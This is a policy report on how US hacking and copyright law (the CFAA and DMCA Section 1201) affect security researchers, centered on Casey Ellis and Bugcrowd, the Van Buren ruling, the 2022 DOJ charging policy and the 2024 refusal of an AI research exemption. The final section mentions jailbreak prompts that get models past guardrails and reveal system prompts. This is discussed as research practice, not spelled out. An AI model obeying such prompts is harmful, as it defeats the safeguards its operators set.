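# Casey Ellis on US hacking and copyright law: protecting security research and AI research

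## Casey Ellis and the two laws that affect security researchers

Casey Ellis is an Australian security entrepreneur who founded Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programs, in 2012. For years he has argued that US law should protect good-faith security research, meaning testing designed to avoid harm and done to get security flaws fixed. His complaint is about two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), from 1986, is the main federal anti-hacking law and punishes access to computers without permission. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), from 1998, bans bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who probes a company's website risks violating the first law, and one who extracts encrypted software from a car risks violating the second, even without stealing or breaking anything.

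### Ellis's career

Before Bugcrowd, Ellis worked as a penetration tester, attacking clients' systems at their request. He ran Bugcrowd for five years, then stepped aside in August 2017 to become chairman and chief technology officer, as Hackett reported in *Top Hackers-For-Hire Startup Names New CEO* (2017). The fullest record of his later roles is Stackforce's *Casey Ellis*, a third-party copy of his CV. It lists him as chief strategy officer from November 2023 and a contracted adviser from October 2024, with no operational role since January 2026. Bugcrowd's *An Experienced Leadership Team* now lists him as "Founder". He has therefore not spoken as a Bugcrowd executive since late 2024, though he advised the company for more than a year after that.

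Alongside his company roles, Ellis sat on the advisory committee of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group with Bugcrowd among its founding members, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. In March 2026 he joined the board of the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit that pays for lawyers when researchers face legal threats they cannot afford to fight.

Bugcrowd's biography also credits Ellis with having "personally advised" the US Department of Justice on CFAA reform. Ellis (2026) wrote more generally, in *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board*, that he had worked with the department and other agencies on cybersecurity policy. Both statements come from Ellis or his company, and the department's release announcing its 2022 policy on CFAA cases names no outside advisers.

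### How a bug bounty works, and why permission matters

In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays the ones who find them. It publishes a policy that lists which systems are open to testing (the scope), what testers must not do, and where to send reports. A tester who finds a flaw writes it up with enough proof for others to reproduce it. Staff then check that the flaw is real and that nobody reported it earlier, and the company fixes it and pays according to how serious it is. A vulnerability disclosure program works the same way but usually doesn't pay.

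The idea is older than Bugcrowd. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), the disclose.io project's history of its own terms, records that Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its browser in October 1995. Bugcrowd turned the practice into a service, supplying the platform, the testers and the staff who sort the reports. Its business depends on outsiders being able to test systems lawfully, so Ellis has had a commercial interest in the legal changes he argues for.

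A bounty policy is also a legal document. Under the CFAA, a company's invitation can be all that keeps a tester's commands to its server from being a crime. Early policies handled this clumsily or not at all. In July 2014, Bugcrowd and the lawyer Jim Denaro of the firm CipherLaw published a free template to address the problem. Ellis said in the release from Bugcrowd (2014) that the key to working with outside researchers was "establishing clarity and trust". The template had companies promise not to "pursue or support any legal action" against people who followed the rules.

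A promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it, and it does not clearly make the access authorized, so a prosecutor could still bring a case. In March 2018 the file-storage company Dropbox went further and declared that research within its policy counted as "authorized" conduct under the CFAA. This wording also bears on criminal liability, because a researcher who has the owner's permission is not accessing the system without authorization. Dropbox also pledged not to bring a DMCA claim. Amit Elazari, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, turned the same idea into a template that any company could copy.

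Disclose.io merged these three efforts. Bugcrowd and Elazari launched it on August 2, 2018 as an open-source set of standard terms containing a safe harbor, a promise not to punish conduct that meets set conditions. According to The Next Web's *Disclose.io wants to create a legal safe harbor for security researchers*, companies promise to respond promptly and not to take legal action, while researchers stay in scope, follow the disclosure rules and take only the data they need to prove the flaw. About 18 companies already used suitable language at launch, according to Bugcrowd (2018). In the same release, Ellis called standardization "the best way to negate any legal or reputational blowback".

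The disclose.io standard-terms project dates from 2018, but Ellis's biographies give different dates for its founding. His CV has August 2018, which matches the launch release and the project's own history. Bugcrowd's page says he co-founded disclose.io in 2014, and Dataversity's *Casey Ellis, CTO, Chairman, and Founder, Bugcrowd* says 2016. The 2014 date probably refers to the Bugcrowd template, an ancestor of the terms, but *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* warns that the template does not show anyone founded disclose.io that year. No event in the project's history matches the 2016 date. A site with advice for researchers existed at the disclose.io address by December 2015, but nothing establishes that the same people ran it.

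The size of the project's list of disclosure programs does not show how widely its terms are used, because an organization can be listed without having adopted them. The list held 426 organizations in December 2018. In November 2020, it grew from 981 to 3,524 entries in a single day, when software imported contact details it had found on the web.

Private permission also has limits that no drafting can remove. A company can authorize tests only on systems it controls, and its website may run on somebody else's servers. Elazari named "mapping third-party interests" among the hardest parts of writing a scope. If a company has published no policy, the researcher has no permission to cite. Ellis seems to have recognized these limits, since he told The Daily Swig in 2018 that disclose.io was a "stopgap" until policies contained such protections.

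Reporters covering these launches gave examples of the danger to researchers, but the examples came from outside the United States and don't show the effect of US law. eWeek's *Security, Legal Groups Aim to Make Software Flaw Disclosure Easier* describes Joshua Rogers, a 16-year-old Australian who reported a hole that could have exposed the records of about 600,000 people. The transport agency responsible called the police. The Next Web described an 18-year-old in Budapest whom the city's transport authority reported after he found a way to change ticket prices. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime* traces US researchers' fear of threats and lawsuits largely to the CFAA and the DMCA.

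### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed a first, narrower computer crime law in 1984, reportedly after the film *WarGames* alarmed President Reagan, and substantially amended it in 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) lists seven kinds of offence in the modern Act, from obtaining national security secrets to trafficking in passwords. Section 1030(a)(2) in Title 18 of the U.S. Code matters most to researchers. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce is protected, which includes practically every computer on the internet.

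This offence requires neither damage nor an intent to cheat anyone. Proving that a flaw is real often means extracting at least a little data, so a careful researcher without permission can meet every element of the offence.

Almost everything therefore depends on what counts as permission. The Act defines "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", but it never defines authorization itself. The text doesn't settle whether a public website authorizes every request its software will answer, or whether breaking the terms of service ends a visitor's permission. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021 but did not fully resolve these questions.

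A first offence under section 1030(a)(2) carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. After an earlier conviction, the maximum is ten years. On a plain reading of "private financial gain", a bounty hunter who strays out of scope while working for a reward could face the five-year maximum. Separate offences cover damage, which includes any impairment to the availability of data or a system. A test that knocks a server offline could qualify even if the tester didn't mean to cause the outage, as long as the access was intentional and unauthorized and the outage caused a loss.

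The Act exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It has no exemption for research.

Private parties who suffer damage or loss from a CFAA violation can also sue within two years, if the case involves one of a few listed harms. The easiest to meet is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, so a company that hires investigators after an unwelcome report can argue that their bill counts when it sues the researcher. The same subsection rules out claims for negligent design of software, so the company's customers cannot use the CFAA to sue over the careless design that caused the flaw.

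A ruling in one of these lawsuits, even one between two businesses, can help define what counts as a crime. The Congressional Research Service, citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr, notes that most published decisions on the Act come from civil cases, and that courts give its words the same meaning in criminal cases.

States have their own computer crime laws, which can cover the same conduct. Elazari named California's in her template. A past state conviction for unauthorized access also counts as an earlier conviction under the CFAA if the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison. On a Delinea podcast, *Episode 94*, Ellis complained that Missouri had a law that "makes F12 potentially a felony crime" (F12 opens a web browser's developer tools) while the CFAA was "being amended by the Department of Justice". The department actually changed its charging policy, its instructions to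 prosecutors on when to bring a case; only Congress can amend the Act. Ellis's underlying point still holds, because a federal charging policy does not bind prosecutors in Missouri.

### Section 1201 and its exemptions

Section 1201 prohibits bypassing a technological protection measure, which is a technical lock, such as encryption or a login, that controls access to a copyrighted work. The ban applies even if nobody copies anything unlawfully. Security researchers constantly encounter these locks because manufacturers use them to keep people from reading the software inside devices.

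Congress wrote several narrow, permanent exceptions into the section, including ones for government investigations, reverse engineering to make programs work together, certain encryption research, and certain acts of "security testing". The Copyright Office considers other exemptions in the triennial rulemaking, a proceeding it holds every three years. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, takes public submissions and sends a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts temporary exemptions by rule. The most recent round ended with the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). Supporters of an exemption have to seek its renewal in each round. Since the seventh round, they have been able to use a streamlined procedure, which the office set up in its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted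 Works*.

In 2015 the Librarian granted an exemption for good-faith security research, with three limits. It covered only consumer devices, land vehicles and some medical implants, required a "controlled" environment, and applied only if the research broke no other law, including the CFAA. A University of Colorado law clinic, representing the computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman, asked the Librarian to remove all three limits. TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* recounts that in October 2018 the Librarian dropped the device limit, extending the exemption to avionics, traffic controls and voting machines. The new text also replaced the controlled environment with one "designed to avoid any harm". It kept the third limit, so a researcher who broke the CFAA under the 2018 rules also lost the copyright exemption, and uncertainty about "authorization" under the CFAA still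 made it unclear who qualified.

The 2018 exemption also lifted only the ban on bypassing locks, not Section 1201's separate restriction on supplying the public with tools to do so. *The disclose.io Newsletter* announced in June 2021 that disclose.io had joined Bugcrowd, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, a digital rights group) and others in opposing the "misapplication" of Section 1201.

Ellis criticized both laws most directly in a 2018 interview with The Daily Swig, where he said that neither the CFAA nor the DMCA included a safe harbor for researchers who disclose bugs. He was right about the CFAA but overstated his claim about the DMCA, which had a statutory exception for security testing and a 2015 exemption that was in force at the time. A fairer complaint would have been that these protections were narrow and that the exemption lasted at most three years before it had to be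 renewed.

### The federal definition of good-faith security research

In May 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith researchers. The CFAA does not define good-faith research, so the department used a definition from copyright rulemaking. Its *9-48.000*, the part of the federal prosecutors' manual that covers the CFAA, adopts the wording that the Register of Copyrights recommended in the October 2021 rulemaking on temporary copyright exemptions. Congress did not enact that definition in either law.

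It has these elements:

- The person accesses a computer *solely* for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability.
- The person works in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
- The resulting information serves *primarily* to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

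The manual's one example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owners. Compared with the 2018 copyright exemption, the department's wording adds online services, which matters a good deal to people who test websites, and omits a condition about copyright infringement.

The department's policy does not mention payment. Someone could argue that a bounty hunter, who tests for money, is not testing "solely" in good faith. The better reading is probably that "solely" describes the purpose of the access and that the reward is separate, especially since the manual singles out extortion and not pay. But a researcher cannot hold the department to that reading, because the policy states that it creates no enforceable rights.

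The commentary *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) called the copyright exemption behind the definition "both too narrow and too vague". The charge of vagueness is fair for "primarily" and "designed to avoid any harm", since a prosecutor judges both after the event. The first element is narrow because it covers only the search for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A person who tests an AI system for biased or harmful answers may not be looking for either.

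## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act: the Van Buren case and the 2022 charging policy

The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* and the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy have lowered the risk that the CFAA poses to security researchers, without changing the text of the Act. Bugcrowd took a side in the court case, and Ellis has commented on both the decision and the policy.

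### The police sergeant and the license plate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a loan. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), Albo secretly recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office, and the FBI then set out to see how far Van Buren would go for money. On the FBI's instructions, Albo offered him about $5,000 to look up a license plate in the state's law enforcement database. Albo claimed he had met a woman at a strip club and wanted to be sure she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car, using his valid credentials.

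Everyone agreed that this broke his department's policy, which allowed searches only for law enforcement purposes. Prosecutors argued that it also broke the CFAA, because he had used his access for a purpose his employer prohibited. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, upheld the conviction. Several other appeals courts had read the same clause more narrowly, and the Supreme Court took the case to settle the disagreement.

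The Van Buren case did not involve security research, but the government's theory would have affected it. Under that theory, breaking a written rule about the use of a computer would be a federal crime, so whoever wrote the rule would decide what was criminal. A website's owner could make security testing a crime under the CFAA by banning it in the terms of service.

### Bugcrowd's brief and Voatz's reply

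In July 2020 Bugcrowd joined a group of security researchers, the EFF, the Center for Democracy and Technology and several security companies in an amicus brief (a filing by outsiders to a case) supporting Van Buren. According to Digital Journal, they argued that a broad reading of the CFAA would deter good-faith research, so flaws that researchers could have found would stay unpatched until attackers found them.

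One of the brief's examples was Voatz, a company with a blockchain-based voting app. Voatz responded with its own brief on September 3, 2020. In its *Statement on Amicus Brief*, the company complained that the researchers wanted an "unfettered ability to attack live systems" without identifying themselves. Voatz told the Court that the CFAA didn't need narrowing and that researchers should get a company's permission before testing its systems.

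Voatz also cited Bugcrowd several times, and Ellis objected publicly. According to CoinDesk's *Voatz Calls for Restrictions on Independent Cybersecurity Research in Supreme Court Brief*, he said that he had signed off on the EFF's brief, that he did not support Voatz's, and that Voatz had not contacted him before filing. The founder of HackerOne, Bugcrowd's main competitor, said much the same.

On September 14 Ellis signed the open letter *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2020) on Bugcrowd's behalf, along with dozens of researchers, several companies and a member of Congress. Much of it concerns a student who tested Voatz's systems. Voatz reported the student to state authorities in 2019, and a federal prosecutor later announced an FBI investigation. Yet Voatz's bounty policy at the time promised to treat testing within its rules as authorized and not to take legal action.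 According to the letter, Voatz rewrote the policy after the news came out to exclude what the student had done. In March 2020 Voatz became the first company that HackerOne removed from its platform.

Voatz told the Court that it could not distinguish the students' research from a hostile attack. That was a reasonable concern during a live election, and a company that can't tell the difference may have to report what it sees. But a company that invites the public to test its systems has to expect unfamiliar traffic. It was also odd for Voatz to demand prior permission when its own program had not asked for it.

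The letter's second example shows why it matters where a test takes place. Researchers at MIT reverse-engineered a copy of the Voatz app and found serious flaws without connecting to the company's servers. Voatz called that work unauthorized as well. The signers replied that it needed no authorization, because the CFAA did not apply to research that accessed no Voatz system, and the 2018 copyright exemption covered the reverse engineering.

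Bugcrowd had a direct business interest in the outcome. The signers argued that, under the broad reading, a tester who broke any term of a disclosure policy would violate the CFAA, even if the policy authorized testing. Every scope document Bugcrowd's customers published would then have set criminal as well as contractual limits for its testers.

### What the Court decided

The Court reversed Van Buren's conviction on June 3, 2021. SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* records a 6–3 vote. Justice Barrett wrote the majority opinion, and Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito.

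Barrett's opinion depends on the word "so" in the Act's definition of exceeding authorized access, which covers information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in those particular circumstances", which would make it a violation to obtain information in breach of any limit on purpose that an employer or website had stated. Barrett took it to refer to the method the definition had just described, namely using a computer that one is allowed to access. On her reading, a worker who may open Folder Y but not Folder X violates the Act by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y for any purpose. Van Buren was entitled to retrieve license-plate records, so his motive made no difference. Thomas replied that whether people are "entitled" to something always depends on the circumstances.

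Barrett described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area inside it. She applied the same test to the clause on access "without authorization". This matters to researchers because that clause is aimed at outsiders, unlike the one prosecutors used against Van Buren.

The majority also warned that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news at work or using a pseudonym on Facebook. It treated these consequences as support for the conclusion it had already drawn from the text. Bugcrowd and its allies got the result they wanted, but the Court's reasoning does not depend on their argument about the value of security research.

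The opinion may also help researchers in private lawsuits. Barrett observed that the Act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus on "technological harms" such as corrupted files. She was supporting her reading of a different clause, in a criminal case, so CPO Magazine's *Supreme Court Decision on Van Buren Case Restricts Excesses of CFAA* goes too far in presenting the observation as a ruling on what a civil plaintiff must show. A company can still argue that the cost of investigating an unwelcome report is a loss.

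### The question in footnote 8

In footnote 8, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether courts should also look at "limits contained in contracts or policies". Orin Kerr, whose brief had urged the purely technical test, wrote in Lawfare that he was at first "a bit bummed" by the lack of a clear answer. He still read the decision to mean that violating terms of service is not a crime, and he saw a hint in the next footnote that the test might be authentication, such as a login.

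This gap affects researchers in practice. If anyone can visit a website but its terms prohibit security testing, the gate is up under Kerr's technical test, and the ban is at most a matter of contract. But the company could cite footnote 8 to argue that its written ban had lowered the gate, and the Supreme Court's opinion would not rule that out.

Ellis told Digital Journal that the ruling had "effectively put a stop to any overly broad use" of the CFAA. That was too strong, though he was more careful elsewhere in the article, where he pointed to footnote 8 as acknowledging "the ambiguity which remains". His claim that the Court considered the Act too antiquated to apply to a case like Van Buren's has less support. Barrett argued from the Act's text, not its age, that it did not cover what Van Buren did.

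Ellis rightly said that the decision "does not change the law itself" and that it was up to Congress to overhaul it. Until then, he wanted organizations to keep adopting safe harbors. This advice follows from footnote 8. Since a written ban might make access unauthorized, researchers have good reason to want written permission.

### The charging policy of May 2022

The Justice Department announced its new policy on May 19, 2022, replacing one from 2014. As the Supreme Court pointed out, the 2014 policy told prosecutors only that charges over terms-of-service violations "may not be warranted", which left them free to bring such charges.

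The new text is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act section of the Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's handbook for federal prosecutors. Its clause on good-faith research applies only if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out such research and intended to. A researcher doesn't need a job in security, a bounty program or permission from the computer's owner to qualify.

Extortion is the one clear exclusion, but the manual doesn't explain when a request for payment becomes extortion. That could matter to someone who reports a flaw to a company with no bounty program and asks for a reward.

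The policy also limits charges against people who aren't doing security research. Prosecutors may not bring an "exceeds authorized access" case merely because someone broke a public website's terms of service. The manual's examples include embellishing a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on housing or job sites. Prosecutors may bring such a case if code or configuration divides a computer into areas and the defendant knowingly entered an area that was entirely off limits.

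For federal prosecutors, this mostly resolves the footnote 8 question in favor of technical barriers. But the manual keeps an exception for contracts and policies that prohibit access to particular files in all circumstances. The EFF objected to that exception. It wanted a rule that defendants must have defeated a technological restriction, according to ITPro's *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review*.

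In a common web test, a researcher logs in to a shopping site and changes the customer number in the web address to see whether the site displays somebody else's orders. If it does, the researcher has found a serious flaw, but has also done something close to the manual's example of a chargeable offence, in which a person authorized to use one account enters another. The researcher would then have to rely on the good-faith clause. It would be safer to open two accounts and try to reach one from the other. Even if the site's terms forbid second accounts, that breach alone would not justify a federal charge.

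Under the manual, prosecutors can use the presence of a barrier to show that a defendant knew the access was unauthorized, even if the barrier didn't work. This applies to much of what researchers find, because security flaws are very often failed barriers.

A company can also withdraw permission by sending an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter. Once someone has received and understood it, the department treats any further access as unauthorized. Bradbury, in *Hacking the CFAA*, sees this as deferring to company rules, and it lets a company that dislikes a researcher's findings strengthen a possible case against the researcher. A researcher who continues could still qualify under the good-faith clause, because the definition of good-faith research does not require authorization. But they would find it harder to persuade a prosecutor that the work was designed to avoid harm.

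Prosecutors must consult the department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS) before charging anyone under the CFAA. If CCIPS formally recommends against the charges in writing, the prosecutor's office must inform the Deputy Attorney General's office before going ahead, and for an "exceeds authorized access" charge it must also get that office's approval. These steps make it harder for a single overzealous prosecutor to bring a weak case, and they are probably the most effective part of the policy, because a defendant cannot enforce the rest. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, reported that lawyers were still telling researchers to be cautious because the policy is no defense in court (reproduced by the blogger Dissent, 2022, in *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”*).

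Discussing the policy on the Delinea podcast the following year, Ellis called the effort to change how the government treats research "a long road". He credited a movement that had grown from "an army of dozens" to hundreds or even thousands of people, and said it was "not just me, and it's not just Bugcrowd". His 2021 point about the Supreme Court applies even more strongly to the policy, because the department can rewrite its manual at any time, whereas the Court's reading of the Act binds every federal judge.

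### How much the policy helps

In the Department of Justice release, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the policy gave researchers "clarity" and that the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. Many researchers welcomed the policy. Matishak reported in *Justice Department softens enforcement of hacking law in 'good faith' cases* that Chris Vickery, known for finding exposed databases, hoped it would help people like him "who fear retaliation for trying to do the right thing".

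If Monaco was right about the past, the policy may not have prevented many prosecutions. Leonard Bailey, who led the cybersecurity unit in CCIPS, said the department had reviewed a decade of its cases and found only one in which it had used the CFAA against a security researcher for doing research (SC Media, *The (still) unanswered questions around the CFAA and ‘good faith’ security research*). The count is the department's own and depends on whom it considers a researcher. It also leaves out investigations that never led to charges, though an FBI investigation alone can badly frighten a student.

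Fear of the law seems to have been far more common than prosecution. ITPro reported that 60% of the researchers who spoke to Bugcrowd in 2020 had failed to report vulnerabilities because they feared prosecution under the CFAA. The figure deserves caution because ITPro gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question, and Bugcrowd had an interest in the answer. It also doesn't distinguish a researcher who once kept quiet about a minor bug from one who stopped reporting altogether. But there is other evidence that the Act discouraged research. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the EFF, told Bradbury that he spent a good deal of his working time with people who were reconsidering specific research because of it.

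Bailey explained the mismatch by saying that researchers had good reason to fear the CFAA, but mainly because of private companies. The policy does not prevent companies from suing under the Act, and Crocker criticized it for failing to reduce the risk of "frivolous or over-broad" civil suits.

State prosecutors can ignore it too. In Missouri, Governor Mike Parson threatened to have a journalist prosecuted for reporting that a state website exposed more than 100,000 teachers' Social Security numbers. The journalist had found them by viewing the page's source code in a browser, which explains Ellis's complaint about the F12 key. The county prosecutor declined the case. In Iowa, a sheriff had two testers from the security company Coalfire arrested inside a courthouse, although the state had hired them to test its security. They were charged with burglary and trespass and faced up to seven years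 in prison before the county dropped the charges. No change to the CFAA would have prevented those charges, although ITPro cites the case as an example of the law's dangers.

The policy also doesn't protect people whose purpose isn't security. The lawyer Cathy Gellis told Bradbury that nothing in it would have stopped the federal prosecution of Aaron Swartz, the programmer and activist charged after he downloaded articles in bulk from the academic archive JSTOR. She is probably right, because Swartz was not looking for a flaw to fix, so the good-faith clause would not have covered him.

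Critics also worried that a later administration could withdraw the policy. Bailey called this "a fair concern" but urged researchers to "take the W" (accept the win). He also invited them to help define good-faith research, saying they were better placed than the government to set the norms. In May 2026, more than a year into a new administration, the Justice Manual still contained the policy text, marked "updated May 2022".

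### The case for going to Congress

Only a change in the law would bind civil plaintiffs. EFF (2022) called the policy an important step that "falls far short" of protecting researchers, and asked for legislation that would limit the Act to malicious break-ins and reduce its sentences. Ellis had asked Congress to overhaul the law a year earlier, but in his Digital Journal comments he did not say what the new text should contain.

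Bailey told SC Media that congressional staff had asked the Justice Department to help define good-faith research, and that it was surprisingly difficult to write an exemption that criminals could not also use. Harley Geiger, then a policy director at the security company Rapid7, accepted the criticism of the policy but warned that Congress might not reach the same result. Nearly every amendment since 1986 has widened the Act's reach, according to CPO Magazine's *DOJ Rules “Good Faith” Security Researchers Will No Longer Be Prosecuted*, which supports his warning.

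If Congress passed a new exemption that defined research more narrowly than the manual does, prosecutors might adopt the narrower definition, and some researchers would lose protection they have now. But even a narrow exemption, if it covered civil claims, would give a researcher sued by a company a defense that a judge has to consider, which the charging policy cannot provide.

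## Section 1201 and the proposed exemption for AI research

Bugcrowd asked for changes to Section 1201 years before anyone proposed an exemption for AI research. The Copyright Office announced a study of the section in December 2015, and in March 2016 Bugcrowd filed joint comments with its competitor HackerOne and the security company Rapid7. They objected mainly to the limits on the permanent exception for security testing. According to Rapid7, researchers could use it only if they had permission from the computer's owner or operator, worked solely for that party's benefit, and broke no other law. The companies wanted Congress to remove all three conditions. They also wanted the office to presume that it would renew a temporary exemption unless circumstances had materially changed.

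The office published its study in June 2017 and agreed with much of this. Rapid7's *Copyright Office Calls For New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* reports that the office advised Congress to relax or drop the permission requirement and to delete the word "solely". The office did not recommend changing the condition about other laws, saying it was unclear whether that condition impeded legitimate research. Only Congress could make these changes, but the office could simplify renewals itself and promised to do so from the next round. Bugcrowd signed the comments as a company, and neither of Rapid7's accounts quotes Ellis.

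### The petition and the wider proposal

The U.S. Copyright Office opened its ninth triennial rulemaking in June 2023. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models, which produce text or images, "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The exemption would also have covered sharing the findings and methods. The office labeled the proposal Class 4. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register of Copyrights' recommendations, notes that Weiss offered no legal wording and did not take part in the hearings, so other supporters largely defined the exemption.

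HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (the industry group that Bugcrowd helped found) and OpenPolicy, led by Amit Elazari of disclose.io, wanted a much broader exemption that extended beyond bias to other harmful outputs, including sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover non-generative AI systems, and Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, gave facial recognition as an example at the hearing. A group of academics that included Longpre joined in the last round of comments. Bugcrowd filed nothing under its own name, and Ellis was not on the hearing panel.

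The council based its draft on the existing exemption for good-faith security research. The text appears in *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memo by the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers on a meeting with the office that August. The draft would have allowed researchers to bypass a technological protection measure to test an AI system for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". They would have had to work in an environment designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the system more trustworthy. The draft gave no defense under the CFAA or any other law.

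The council told the office that the existing exemption, which covers only security flaws, might not protect a researcher who gets a chatbot to discriminate by race.

Like the security exemption, the draft required the researcher to work on a lawfully acquired device or have authorization from the operator of the computer running the AI system. This condition, which caused trouble later, suits someone who buys a device and takes it apart but does little for someone who wants to test a chatbot on a company's servers against the company's wishes. Supporters of the exemption mostly described the second situation.

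### What the supporters could show

The supporters listed three kinds of obstacle as technological protection measures: account requirements, rate limits (caps on how fast a user can send requests) and guardrails (filters and training meant to stop a model from producing harmful output).

Their examples came from published research. One study of jailbreak prompts, which are inputs written to get a model past its guardrails, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because Ernie was optimized for Chinese and repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The image service Midjourney banned a researcher who had reported that it reproduced copyrighted pictures, then banned the accounts he opened afterwards. The company also added a threat of legal action to its terms.

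The academics attached an open letter signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals. According to the August memo, the signers wrote that independent researchers feared legal risks and lacked the protection that security researchers had. The comparison with security research referred, according to the memo, "among other things", to the exemption under Section 1201. The number of signatures is good evidence that the worry was widespread, but weaker evidence that it was about Section 1201 in particular, because a researcher could instead fear a lawsuit over a site's terms of service.

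### The opponents' case

Most of the opponents represented copyright owners or the companies that protect their works. Steven Englund spoke for the film, music, video game and news industries. Two other opponents license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The fourth, ACT, is a trade association for app developers.

They argued first that the proposal was too broad. Englund told the hearing that it would reach "any computer under the sun", including game consoles and the login systems of streaming services that use AI to make recommendations. Michael Ayers, for the Blu-ray group, asked whether it would cover a disc player with an AI tool for sharpening the picture. Harley Geiger, who had moved from Rapid7 to run the Hacking Policy Council, answered that testing such a tool for racial disparities was the sort of research he had in mind. He added that several existing exemptions apply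 to computer programs in general, whereas his was limited to programs that run AI.

Geiger had a point about the existing exemptions, but his answer also confirmed the Blu-ray group's fear. A disc player contains real encryption, so testing one could well require bypassing the kind of lock that Section 1201 protects. Such research might have made a strong case for an exemption, but the supporters hadn't submitted any.

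The opponents' second argument was that nobody had identified a technological protection measure that the researchers needed to bypass. David Taylor, counsel for the DVD group, said that the only traditional access control he had heard about was a password, and that nobody was proposing to crack passwords. He argued that the researchers' obstacle was the terms of use, which this rulemaking could not change. He also called the record thin compared with the one for the security exemption, whose supporters had brought "example after example" to several proceedings.

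Morgan Reed of ACT agreed that testing for bias was important but doubted that copyright law was the right place to deal with it. He said a company cannot tell an unannounced researcher from a malicious hacker, so it has good reason to block both. Geiger replied that the exemption would still let companies do so. He said it would only shield researchers from liability under Section 1201, a protection no other body could grant.

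At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Kevin Li of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the Register on exemptions, asked whether using a jailbreak prompt to reveal information about an AI system would violate Section 1201. Taylor said no, Ayers doubted that it would, and Englund said the record was too thin for him to give an opinion. Geiger said it would if the information was a protected work and the guardrail was preventing access to it.

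So Geiger, the researchers' advocate, was arguing that a common research technique could be illegal, while lawyers for copyright interests doubted it. He had to argue this because, under the rules of the proceeding, the office grants an exemption only if Section 1201 is hindering lawful activity or is likely to within three years. As a fallback, he said that if such techniques did not count as circumvention, the office should "clarify in writing" that they did not. The council and the academics repeated that request in August.

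### Support from inside the government

Two days before the hearing, CCIPS, the Justice Department section that reviews proposed CFAA charges, wrote to the office in support of the researchers. It said that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs "should be similarly exempted", as security research already was. It also acknowledged that the existing exemption might not cover research outside security. In May, Senator Mark Warner urged the office to consider expanding that exemption to cover research on safety flaws, including bias, and asked for clear indicators of good faith.

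NTIA also supported an exemption, but it wanted to drop the council's requirement for authorization from the operator, since most of the research in the record had none. It also wanted to drop the requirement about lawfully acquired devices. It accepted the researchers' statements that fear of Section 1201 was discouraging them, separately from the risk of losing their accounts. It noted that a user agreement might forbid the same conduct, but that breaking the agreement could carry a lighter penalty than violating the statute.

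Even so, NTIA thought that most of the techniques fell outside Section 1201. Its one exception was a jailbreak prompt that gets a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers.

### The refusal of October 2024

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption on October 18, 2024, and the Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations in a rule that took effect ten days later. She agreed with the supporters that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she recommended against the exemption because they had not shown that Section 1201 was what obstructed the research.

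She first narrowed the proposal to what the evidence covered, which was generative AI systems that companies run as online services and that researchers test without permission. The supporters had cited research on models that anyone can download, but had not shown that the law impeded it. One of their own papers explained that researchers favored such models because no company could close a researcher's account.

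For the online services, Perlmutter concluded that the harm came from the companies' control of their platforms. Even with an exemption, a company could suspend accounts, change a model during a study or withhold information about which model is running. To support this, she quoted the academics' own paper: "Legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions".

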